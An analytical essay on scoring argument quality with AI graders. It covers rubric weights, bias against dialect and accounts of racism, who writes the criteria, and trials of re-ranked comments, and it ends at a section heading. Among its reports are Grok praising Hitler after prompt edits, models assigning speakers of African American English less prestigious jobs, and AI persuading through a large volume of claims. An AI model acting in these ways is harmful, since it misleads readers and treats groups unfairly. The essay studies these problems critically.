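Suppose a newspaper scores two comments about bus fares on a scale of 1 to 3. Comment X is carefully reasoned but dull, and comment Y is gripping but less carefully reasoned.

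| | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of .6, .1 and .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.10 |

The two sets of weights rank the comments in opposite orders, even if every rater agrees on all six scores. X scores one point higher on cogency and two points lower on effectiveness, so it ranks first whenever cogency has more than twice the weight of effectiveness. A more accurate grader would not help anyone decide whether cogency should have that much weight.

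Changing the weights cannot reverse a pair in which one argument scores at least as high on every dimension, and trade-offs are less common when the dimensions rise and fall together. Among the Dagstuhl experts, cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81. If such scores followed a normal distribution, switching from ranking by cogency alone to ranking by effectiveness alone would reverse about 20% of pairs (arccos(.81)/π). Switching from equal weights on the two to cogency alone would reverse about 10%. But a newspaper that features ten comments out of 1,000 is choosing between comments with similar scores, so even a modest reshuffle changes which ones it features.

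A dimension on which nearly everyone gets the same score hardly affects the ranking, even if the rubric gives it a large weight. In Liu's study of the House of Commons, the panel of models gave 81% of contributions the middle score for respect, and the variance of its scores was about four times as large for justification as for respect (.73 against .18). If the two scores were simply added, justification would largely determine the ranking.

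### Choices that come before the weights

Someone first has to decide which qualities to score. In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) base the Discourse Quality Index on Habermas's theory rather than on every theory of deliberation, which they say would have made it unwieldy and inconsistent. They also leave out one of Habermas's own requirements, sincerity, because coders cannot observe it. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues narrowed a list of more than 20 attributes to six, partly based on how far raters agreed in pilot studies. Both decisions are sensible, but they favour qualities that are easy to see over qualities that may matter more.

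How a rubric defines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it lists. Take a speaker who says, "My neighbour missed a hospital appointment because she could not afford the fare. Make the buses free." This could get 5 out of 5 on the justification criterion of Gelauff and colleagues, which rewards any example or anecdote. Under the original Index, a conclusion supported only by illustrations counts as "inferior justification" and gets 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. Its coders may credit an unstated link between reason and conclusion only if everyone in the debate would clearly understand it.

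Even two versions of the same Index can rank speakers differently. Steenbergen and colleagues give the top score for two complete justifications, including when each supports a different demand. Liu gives it for an argument with several explicitly linked premises. A speaker who briefly justifies both free buses and longer library hours could get a 3 under Steenbergen's rule and a 2 under Liu's. A speaker who builds one long, careful case for free buses could get a 2 under Steenbergen's and a 3 under Liu's.

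The examples in a rubric can teach a grader a narrower standard than the rubric's definitions set out. Liu's definition allows empirical, moral and procedural reasons. But the example of a top-scoring argument, which the models saw in their prompt, cites a technical agency's error rates for facial recognition and an Act of Parliament, while the example of a weak premise is "because it is wrong". A grader could easily learn from these examples that statistics and statutes are good reasons and moral objections are poor ones. The examples at the top and bottom of the scale do both argue for a ban, so they give the grader no reason to associate one side with quality.

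Whoever writes the rubric also chooses how much text gets a single score. The original Index scores each speech as a whole, even if the same person gives several. Someone who gives two complete justifications in one speech gets a 3. If an interruption splits the speech and leaves one justification in each half, each half gets a 2. Liu capped contributions at 200 words and split them where the topic changed. Such limits may suit parliamentary debate, but they could separate a long personal account from the proposal it supports.

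Finally, some speech gets no score. The Index covers only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, or a proposal about what to do. This spares people who ask a clarifying question, but it also leaves out anyone who describes a problem without proposing a solution. Gelauff and colleagues removed statements of fewer than 100 characters because short ones were often unreliable or dealt with technical problems. A newspaper that sorts comments by score has to decide where to put the unscored ones, and if it puts them last, a clarifying question ranks below the lowest-scoring proposal.

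### Should appeals to the common good score highest?

One dimension of the Index shows how a rubric can favor one side of a political argument. Under "content of justifications", a speech scores 0 if it mentions the interests of a particular group or constituency, 1 if it is neutral, and 2 if it appeals to the common good. Bus drivers who ask for higher pay would score 0, while a commuter who says that free buses would make the whole city better off would score 2.

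The ranking follows from Habermas's principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences. Steenbergen and colleagues allow appeals to self-interest but expect speakers to show that it is compatible with the common good. They also count helping the least advantaged as serving the common good. An argument that free buses would help low-income residents could therefore get a 0 for appealing to a group's interests and a 2 for appealing to the common good. Their coders can record both scores, but a grader that returns one number can give only one of them.

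Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), explains why such a ranking can be unfair. Social movements have found that claims by workers or the poor tend to look like "special interests", while policies that suit dominant groups pass for the interest of all. Young also thinks that people in different social positions know different things about how society works, so a debate that discourages them from speaking about their own position loses information. The political theorist Jean Elshtain, whom Young criticises, feared, however, that if citizens speak mainly as members of groups, they stop looking for anything they share and politics becomes a contest of power.

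Liu left this dimension out before scoring any speeches because of this dispute, because earlier research had found the ranking unstable across settings, and because the dimension had performed worst in a comparison of measures on Twitter. Liu dropped two other dimensions for more practical reasons. Freedom to participate hardly varies in the Commons because the Speaker controls who talks, and almost nobody gets a good score for seeking compromise in adversarial debates.

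The omission makes Liu's rubric a better measure of reasoning, since a group can argue well or badly for its own interests. But people who want public debate to be about more than private advantage would object to the omission. A newspaper could address both concerns by labelling whose interests a comment appeals to and leaving that label out of the quality score.

### The objection to dispassionate argument

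A more far-reaching objection is to the ideal of calm, orderly reason-giving itself. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation excludes people who are less likely to argue in a way others recognise as "characteristically deliberative". She had in mind women, racial minorities and the poor (Curato, Dryzek and colleagues, *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, 2017). She drew on studies of American juries, in which members of these groups spoke less, were interrupted more often and rarely became foreman.

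A grader that reads only text removes some of these disadvantages, because it cannot interrupt anyone or see who is speaking. It can still cause what Young called internal exclusion, in which people are in the room but others give their words less weight because of how they speak. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) contrasts this with external exclusion, which keeps people out of the room.

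Chambers sets out three arguments Young made against treating dispassionate speech as the neutral standard. The first is that speakers can use a detached tone to disguise self-interest. The second is that the people judged not neutral enough come overwhelmingly from less powerful groups. The third is that rhetoric can improve a discussion, because speakers must attend to a particular audience's needs to move it. All three apply to graders. The first resembles the finding that graders can score polished, confident text higher than its evidence warrants. The third is a problem for any single score, because a grader lacks information about the writer's intended audience.

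Many deliberative democrats accepted much of this criticism. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) describe how theorists replaced the early ideal of giving "reasons" with that of giving "relevant considerations", which can include testimony and stories. Curato and colleagues report that the Index also gained an indicator for storytelling. They reject the charge that deliberation is only for the educated, and point to village meetings in South India that helped poor people to act politically. The meetings are good evidence that poor people can take part and benefit, but they do not show that poor people's contributions would score well on a rubric.

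Other theorists reply that the critics misunderstood the ideal. In *Impassioned Democracy*, Neblo (2020) argues that for deliberative democrats the opposite of reason is arbitrary power, not emotion. He says emotions supply the raw material for moral reasoning, much as the senses do for science. His example is a citizens' panel in Oregon that examined mandatory minimum sentences for repeat drunk drivers. One participant gave a harrowing account of being hit by an impaired driver, and the panel turned this and other stories into reasons for and against the policy. The example also shows a weakness in scoring each contribution separately, since a grader of cogency might give a high score to the panel's final statement and a low score to the testimony that made it possible.

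Three of the Index's creators co-wrote *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010), which warns that widening the standard to every kind of communication may also admit manipulation. It suggests dividing a debate into stages, where stories and rhetoric could dominate some stages as long as people weigh reasons systematically in at least one. *Deliberation and Non-Deliberative Communication* keeps deliberation distinct and values other kinds of communication separately. For a newspaper, the first approach would mean scoring whole discussions, and the second would mean scoring testimony on its own scale.

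A rubric for cogency can meet much of the criticism, without lowering its standard, if it treats testimony as evidence and has the grader judge what that evidence supports. The neighbour's missed appointment is strong evidence that fares keep some people from hospital, but weak evidence of how many. A rubric that scores all anecdotes low, or all of them high, will therefore be wrong about one of these conclusions. This approach does not answer Young's point about audiences, and the grader must still look past the storyteller's style.

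### Dialect and accounts of racism

Research on software that detects offensive comments gives reason to doubt that graders will look past style. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English or by someone who identified as African American. The classifiers had learned this from human ratings. When the researchers drew raters' attention to a tweet's dialect, the raters became less likely to call it offensive, so a change in the instructions changed the labels treated as correct.

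The subject of a comment can have a similar effect. Cinoo Lee, Kristina Gligorić and colleagues (2024) studied posts on a neighbourhood social network in which people described their own experiences of racism. Five moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic. Human users also flagged them disproportionately, but less so when the researchers reworded the platform's guidelines.

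Language models also react to dialect when they are not asked about civility. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and standard American English, some of them matched in meaning. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English.

None of these studies measured scores for cogency, and the models they tested are now old. But some rubrics include civility in their definition of reasoning. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, for example, define reasoning as making specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation". An angry but well-supported account of discrimination could fail to meet that definition because of its tone. Even if the rubric never mentions tone, a grader might still give lower scores to arguments written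 in the dialect. A newspaper could test for this by having speakers of both dialects word the same arguments and comparing the scores.

### Who writes the criteria

At least two organisations usually shape a grader's standards. The company that makes the model trains it and sets rules for its behaviour, and the platform that uses it writes the prompt. Under OpenAI's published Model Spec, the company's rules outrank the instructions of a business that uses the model. A newspaper that grades arguments with an OpenAI model can therefore apply its own rubric only within the limits OpenAI sets.

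How a developer trains a model matters most where the rubric is vague. Liu's two human coders interpreted the definition of counterarguments very differently, but every pair of the four models agreed more closely, with an AC1 above .71. The models seem to have resolved the ambiguity in similar ways, and nobody at the newspaper or in Parliament would have chosen that interpretation.

A platform can also adopt a rubric that someone else wrote. Three of the six researchers on Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' study worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit whose comment classifiers *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* have used. Before the raters saw any comments, a proprietary model selected the ones more likely to show the study's six attributes. When many newspapers use the same classifier, they all adopt one company's definition of a good comment.

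#### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's answers. In February 2025, users discovered that its prompt told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and the company began publishing Grok's prompts.

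Publishing the prompt helped outsiders follow what happened next. In July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. But in its apology, xAI mainly blamed outdated instructions in separate code, which an update had reactivated for 16 hours. Someone who had read only the published prompt would not have seen those instructions.

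Deliberate changes may matter more than accidental ones. *The New York Times* reported in September 2025 that Musk had publicly objected when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix the answer, and the next day Grok named low birth rates. Grok was answering questions rather than scoring arguments, but a grader takes its instructions in the same way. A change to a score is also harder to notice than a strange reply, because readers have nothing to compare the score with.

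#### The US order on ideological neutrality

Governments can influence criteria through what they buy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their procurement procedures by March 2026.

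There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A government shouldn't buy a grader that quietly marks down one side, and the order responds to real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. The order also permits ideological judgments that the user asks for or can easily see, which encourages disclosure.

The order names one set of ideas as the example of bias, so the government of the day decides what counts as biased. The Index gives its top score for respect to speakers who say something positive about the groups a policy would help. One official could see that as ordinary courtesy and another as a dogma about inclusion. Under the order, an agency could still put this criterion in its own prompt, but a company that built it into a model might worry about losing contracts. The order formally covers only federal purchases, but if companies prefer to maintain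 one model for all customers, it could also affect graders that newspapers use.

### Rubrics written by citizens

Alternatively, the people whose arguments are graded could write the criteria. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review offers a possible format. Panels of 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens study a ballot measure and write a statement of the arguments for and against it, which goes to every voter. A similar panel could hear from teachers, debaters and critics such as Young's followers, then decide what a newspaper's grader should reward. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues note that panels this small often fail to represent the population, while assemblies of 150 or more do better but cost more.

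Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, have tried something similar with a whole model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's suggestions. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. This shows that a company can train a working model on principles it did not write.

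The researchers still had a lot of influence. They chose whom to invite, removed some suggestions, merged others and turned the results into instructions a model could use. A panel that writes a rubric would depend on its organisers in the same way.

A panel that sets the weights would also need a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose a panel of three sets the weights for comments X and Y. Two members choose .6 for cogency, .1 for effectiveness and .3 for reasonableness, which puts X first. The third chooses .1, .8 and .1, which puts Y first. If the organisers average the weights, Y wins by 2.33 to 2.10, although two of the three members prefer a rubric that ranks X higher. If the panel votes on complete sets of weights instead, X wins.

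A public rubric would not necessarily be fairer to minorities either. Most citizens may think a calm tone is a sign of good reasoning, and the fact that human users flagged accounts of racism suggests that many would write the bias back in. A panel could reduce this risk by including enough people from the affected groups and by testing its draft on real comments before adopting it. Its rubric would still favour some arguments over others, but the people subject to it would know who had made that choice and could ask a later panel to change it.

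## What automated scoring could do for public debate, and the trials so far

A newspaper could gain nothing from scoring arguments, even with a fair rubric written by the people it applies to. Scoring is worth doing only if it improves what people write, what readers see, or how well writers or readers reason.

### The case for a cheap critic

One *New York Times* op-ed used in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) had 1,317 comments. Reading each for half a minute would take about 11 hours, so nearly everyone reads only the top few, and the order of the comments determines which arguments they see.

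Many sites rank posts by popularity. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that earlier research found that sensational, moralising and toxic posts attract more engagement, as do posts that attack the other side. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear points out that a few early votes can set off a cascade of further votes, and that an essay by someone with 37 subscribers will probably go unread however good it is.

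A language model could grade all 1,317 comments for about $130 at most, based on the 5 to 10 cents per essay that philosophybear's cheapest method costs. It would be useful here if it tracked good reasoning better than likes do, even if it didn't match an expert. In some tests, models agree with experts almost as well as the experts agree with one another.

Scores could also change what people write. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to adapt if widely used algorithms start to favour constructive posts. If the writer of the bus argument knows that a comment will rank higher if it explains how the city would replace the fare money, readers may get a better argument, or the writer may discover there is no good answer and reconsider.

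### When persuasion does not depend on accuracy

AI systems have made this case stronger, because they now persuade better than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss British policies by text with an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

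The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of .05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

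There were only thirteen groups, and the researchers did not vary accuracy on purpose, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, typically ten months later.

Even so, the findings are a good reason to score cogency separately from effectiveness. If readers can't tell a well-founded case from a pile of claims, their votes won't reflect the difference. With a separate score, they could see when a comment is persuasive but rests on premises nobody has supported. A single score for how "convincing" a comment is would instead reward whoever uses an AI to produce the most claims.

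### Highlighting misleading rhetoric

*Design Sketches*, published by the research organisation Forethought in December 2025, proposes two forms an inexpensive automated critic might take. One is software that marks doubtful passages in whatever a person is reading. It would break the text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from any work the text cites, and run classifiers trained to spot faults such as selective quotation, insinuation and hidden assumptions. It would then judge how serious each fault is and show only the most useful flags, each with a one-line explanation. Readers could hide whole categories of flag, and writers could run the same software on their drafts.

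In the bus argument, the software might underline the claim that free buses would end traffic jams and note that the writer gives no evidence for it. Fetching the cited works would be especially valuable, because graders given only the text can give credit for invented citations.

Forethought names cost and speed as possible limits. Someone who reads 30 pages in an hour reads about 600 sentences. Annotating them with five requests per sentence and 1,000 tokens per request would take 3 million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Few readers would pay that, but a publisher needs to annotate each page only once. Even at $100 per hour of reading, a page would cost about $3.30, or a thirtieth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it.

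### Tracking who has been right

The other proposal is to rate speakers instead of texts. Software would collect a public figure's past statements, pick out specific claims and sort them into statements of fact, predictions and promises. A model would check the statements of fact against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the speaker did. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim and could look up the evidence behind it. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

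Forethought thinks this is already more or less feasible, but lists several difficulties and suggests responses to most of them. The last column shows what each response leaves unsolved.

| Difficulty | Suggested response | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Many claims are vague | Average the score over the plausible meanings | Someone has to decide how likely each meaning is |
| People dispute the facts | Let users choose the sources they trust, or mark the claim as controversial | Users who trust different sources will see different ratings of the same speaker |
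| Speakers play safe or delete old claims | Also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes them | Someone has to decide what is interesting |
| Unreliable speakers will attack the ratings or set up rival ones | Let anyone audit the method, and perhaps each assessment | Few people will do so |
| Speakers may sue | Publish the method and present the ratings only as its results | A court may not accept this defence |

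A vague claim's score can depend heavily on how the software weights the claim's possible meanings. Suppose a mayor promised that bus fares would "stay affordable", and fares then rose in line with inflation. If the software gives a 60% weight to the meaning "no increase beyond inflation" and 40% to "no increase", the promise scores 0.6. Reversing the weights lowers the score to 0.4.

Forethought also worries that too few people would care enough to use such ratings and suggests starting with a small, keen audience, such as people who follow technology pundits.

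A speaker's track record helps readers judge premises they can't check themselves, such as a mayor's claim about how many people ride the bus. It doesn't show whether those premises are relevant to the conclusion or sufficient to support it. Someone who has never stated a false fact can still draw a hasty conclusion, and a poor record doesn't rule out a good argument.

### How much power the score has

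The same score can have very different effects, depending on what a platform does with it.

| Use | What the score affects | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | The writer's next draft | The writer |
| Label | How readers judge a text | Each reader |
| Ranking | Which texts most readers see | Readers who look beyond the top |
| Exclusion | Which texts anyone sees | Nobody, unless writers can appeal |

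Mistakes become more harmful and harder to notice further down the table. A writer can recognize bad private advice, but readers can't object to the removal of a comment they never saw.

Scores influence a discussion least when no participant sees them. Gelauff and colleagues used GPT-4's scores this way to evaluate a feature of the Stanford discussion platform. When someone hasn't asked to speak for three minutes, the platform shows them a message that invites them to contribute and may, for example, ask what someone who disagrees would say. It skips some of these messages at random, which allows a fair comparison. People asked to speak within 30 seconds of 10.5% of the 27,899 messages sent, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped, a relative increase of 65%.

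Statements that followed a message scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those that followed a skipped message. About 39% of the statements after a message would not have been made without it, and the average would have fallen if these had been much worse. The scores are only weak evidence about reasoning because they measure features such as whether a speaker gives an example. Gelauff and colleagues leave the link between discussion quality and changes of opinion to later work.

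### Private feedback to the writer

RoastMyPost, a free web application, checks draft essays and displays comments beside the text. One check looks up facts on the web, and another looks for fallacies without searching. Its developer warns that false alarms are common and that nobody should treat the results as publicly authoritative. One early user reported that the tool had marked a post's main thesis as false, using as evidence most of the arguments the post was written to rebut. The user could dismiss that comment, but it would have misled readers if it had been published as a label.

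*CrossWeave* (2026) describes a discussion platform that gives users feedback while they draft a reply. A model acting as a patient teacher comments on the draft's strengths and suggests how to improve it. The platform also shows three simulated replies from different kinds of reader, and disables the submit button for several seconds to give the user time to reconsider.

Trials in education suggest that such feedback can improve reasoning a little. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews several. In one, 269 trainee teachers in Germany reasoned about another teacher's recommendation for a student. Those whose feedback was adapted to their answers gave better justifications than those who got fixed feedback, but the type of feedback accounted for less than 2% of the variation in quality.

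Small gains could add up over years of commenting if writers kept them once the feedback stopped. The review's evidence on this is mixed and comes from programming courses, where models explained error messages. In a trial with 257 students, almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback did. In another, with 248 students, those who had received feedback later finished their assignments significantly faster without it. Learning to fix a coding error may also have little in common with learning to spot a weak premise.

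Feedback that challenges a writer's argument may help more than praise. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people wrote notes like those volunteers attach to misleading social media posts. GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it or gave a neutral response, and the writers had seven minutes to revise. The paper attributes the better notes to engagement with counterarguments. Other people rated the notes, so the result doesn't depend on a model's assessment of its own advice. But a better note doesn't show that the writer would write a better one next time.

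A model can also give counterarguments to a whole group. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials in which small groups chatted for ten minutes about whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot raised arguments nobody had mentioned. Those discussions covered a broader range of arguments, even when participants knew the bot was an AI. This should help with global sufficiency, but a broader range doesn't show that participants weighed the new arguments well.

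### Labels for readers

*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that does part of what Forethought proposes. The extension highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests web searches and poses questions about the text. It does not label comments as true or false, partly because people tend to trust such labels too much. In an earlier study the paper cites, users adopted an AI's credibility ratings even when the ratings were wrong and their own judgment had been right.

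The extension's model identified fallacies with an average accuracy of 84%, but most of its flags could still be mistakes if fallacies are rare. Suppose one comment in ten contains a fallacy, and the model is right 84% of the time both for comments with a fallacy and for those without. Out of 1,000 comments, it would correctly flag 84 and wrongly flag 144.

Eighteen people tried the extension on an online forum, and it made them both more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. Lim and colleagues warn that readers may rely on it too much or assume that a comment without a highlight is sound. More cynicism is an improvement only if it is directed mainly at bad arguments, and the study doesn't show that it was.

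A number may influence readers more than a highlight. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had people choose between comments. Some participants saw only how popular each comment was, and others also saw an "Expert Score" from 0 to 10, produced by a language model. In the first group, 50.9% chose the comment with the higher Expert Score, compared with 68.5% in the second.

This result mainly shows that people follow a number labelled as expert. Wu and Zhao present it as a shift towards better content, but they measured better content with the same score that participants saw. Random numbers with the same label might have had a similar effect, and the study had no group that saw them. The study also provides no evidence about cogency, because the score measured values from positive psychology, such as well-being and good relationships.

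### Ranking

Logora, whose software runs reader debates for publishers, already ranks comments by a score from 0 to 100. According to Logora's *Argument quality score*, the score depends on whether the comment passed moderation by AI and people, whether it cites sources that the publisher has approved, how other readers responded, and whether a journalist recommended, pinned or quoted it. Citing approved sources can add as many as 20 points. The highest-scoring comments appear at the top of each side of the debate.

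Despite the name, none of the four directly tests whether the premises support the conclusion. A comment could gain points for an approved source that has little to do with its claim. Counting upvotes also makes the score depend partly on popularity, which it is meant to replace. But the formula is easier for readers to understand than a single number from a model, and it leaves part of the judgment to people.

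The blogger Philosophybear proposes a different kind of ranking, to find neglected essays on the newsletter platform Substack. Writers would submit essays to a common pool, and models would pick the best. Philosophybear tested this on 57 entries to a review contest that another blog's readers had judged. Two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, read the essays in pairs and scored each from 0 to 10. Every essay appeared in ten pairs, as the first essay in five and the second in the other five.

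The average of the two models' rankings correlated at .76 with the readers' ranking, and four of the readers' five favourites were in the models' top five. This is impressive for a simple prompt, and it suggests that a model could find essays that many people would enjoy. But philosophybear stresses that the test measures popularity, not merit, and that models' errors are not random, and therefore warns against making the models the only way for essays to reach readers.

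The experiment also shows that a grader can go wrong because it was given a faulty file. While preparing the results, philosophybear asked Opus to defend a low score and learned that the file contained four essays stuck together. A software bug had spoiled 14 files, some of them by cutting essays short. A writer who saw only a low ranking could not have known this, which is a good reason to show writers the exact text the model graded.

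#### Re-ranked news comments

Saltz and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw showed 460 American news readers mock-up comment sections, each with ten comments, for two *New York Times* articles, one a political op-ed and the other a list of restaurants. One group saw comments in the newspaper's own order, and the others saw the comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

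For the op-ed, readers found the constructive comments more informative and trustworthy than the newspaper's selection, by about half a standard deviation. They also found them more interesting and expected less hostility towards new commenters. Curious comments had similar effects and also made readers expect more respect. Personal stories made no significant difference, and some readers saw them as emotional or biased. No ranking made readers significantly more likely to say they would return.

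The restaurant article produced fewer effects, though readers again found constructive comments more informative. The paper also reports that personal stories seemed more informative, but the average it gives for them is lower than the average for the newspaper's order, so either the claim or the figures must be wrong.

These results reflect readers' impressions of a comment section and don't measure what they learned. A comment can seem informative but be false, as Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners showed. Each combination of ranking and article also had only one set of ten comments, so the effects could be due to those particular comments. Constructive comments tended to be the longest. Some readers took the length as a sign of thought, but many others found it tiring.

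#### Six months of re-ranked feeds

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger trial from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned participants to keep their normal feeds or to get one of five algorithms. One algorithm moved up posts and comments that Jigsaw's classifiers scored highly for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion. Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down. The researchers had planned to include a classifier for nuance, but dropped it because it mostly responded to length.

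Together, the five algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. The algorithm that only promoted good qualities had no significant effect. The one that also demoted insults reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. In an earlier ten-day trial on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down and found a reduction of 2.1 points.

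The trial also included an approximate test of whether participants' beliefs about the news were true. In each survey, participants saw five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and had to say which events had happened. The algorithms did not improve their answers. The estimated effect was −0.024 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.07. For the algorithm that only promoted reasoning and similar qualities, the interval was about −0.09 to 0.17, so it may have helped a little or not at all.

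This is weak evidence against scoring. Reasoning was one of several promoted qualities, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and recognising headlines takes little reasoning. Even an algorithm that added posts from 95 reliable news outlets did not raise scores on the headline test, so those scores may be hard to change. However, participants who weren't Democrats scored 0.147 standard deviations worse under the new algorithms, while Democrats' scores did not change significantly. The researchers made two dozen such comparisons, so this result may be due to chance. Still, a platform that changes its ranking should check whether some groups end up less well informed.

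### Exclusion

A comment on Logora must score at least 50 points to pass, and the company plans to let readers whose scores stay above a threshold publish longer opinion pieces. Readers with low scores would then lose the chance of a bigger audience, as well as a place near the top of the page.

*LLMs for online discussion moderation* proposes that a model read every comment before publication and compare it with values that the site's host has written down, such as politeness and respect for facts. If the comment failed, the model would explain why and perhaps suggest new wording. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal. The paper acknowledges that it is a form of censorship, but argues that it is acceptable because each host controls only one site and people can leave.

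It also suggests ways to limit the model's power. Users could spend "override points", earned through approved comments or long membership, to publish a comment that the model had rejected. They could also stake money on an appeal to a human moderator and get it back if the moderator sided with them. The host could study the overrides to find errors in the model's instructions. However, the people the model rejects most often would earn the fewest points through approved comments, and requiring a stake would favour the rich.

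A milder version would publish every comment with separate ratings for qualities such as logic, politeness and factual content, and let readers set their own minimums. Most readers would probably keep the host's default settings, so the host would still have a lot of influence. But a reader who suspected that the logic rating was biased could switch it off and see the comments it had hidden.

### Measuring whether people reason better

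Most of these trials measured the quality of texts, people's impressions or their feelings towards opponents. The trainee teachers' justifications and the headline quiz come closer to measuring whether people reason better or believe truer things, which matters most. A newspaper could test this directly by borrowing a design from scientific peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial of about 20,000 reviews at a machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups, in which a model gave feedback on none, half or all of the reviews.

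The newspaper could divide its articles in the same way and score none, half or all of the comments on each. The half-scored articles would show whether scoring some comments also affects the others. If the unscored comments there were better than those on articles without scores, commenters would seem to be learning from one another.

It could then test readers who had spent some months with or without scores, using new, unscored arguments. Half of each group would read a sound argument, and the other half the same argument without the premise it depends on. People who reason well should find the sound version much more persuasive. If the gap between the two versions were larger among readers used to scores, those readers would have learned something from the scores. A quiz on disputed facts with known answers, such as what happened to traffic in cities that stopped charging bus fares, would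 show whether their beliefs were also more accurate.

Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations on the quiz at the usual 5% significance level, and more to compare gaps between two versions of an argument. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and only 3,739 people completed their final survey. A newspaper would find it easier to run a trial, because its readers already visit the site and it controls the page they see.

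## How graders' views could become entrenched, and what would limit it

A trial that lasts a few months can't show what would happen if newspapers scored arguments for ten years. Over that time, a small bias might feed on itself:

1. The scores decide which arguments people see.
2. Writers learn what scores well and imitate it.
3. AI companies train new models on what those writers publish, and the new models grade by the same standard.
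4. Most sites use the same few models, so one site's mistakes don't offset another's.
5. People who reject the standard argue in ways that score badly, so few readers see their objections.

If every step holds, the views built into the first graders could come to define what counts as a good argument, which would be capture even if nobody intended it.

How far the process goes depends on how many writers are influenced by the scores. Suppose two sides of a debate start out equal, and the grader lowers one side's scores by 0.2 standard deviations. As calculated earlier, that side then gets about 41% of the places in the top tenth. Suppose also that some of the next year's writers split between the sides in the same proportions as the featured comments, while the rest still split evenly.

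| Writers who follow the featured comments | Marked-down side's share after five years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | Close to 0% |
| Nine in ten | 23% | 15% |
| Half | 42% | 42% |
| One in ten | 49% | 49% |

One side disappears only if every writer follows the featured comments. Otherwise its share shrinks and then levels off, so the main question is how strong each step is.

### Scores decide what people see

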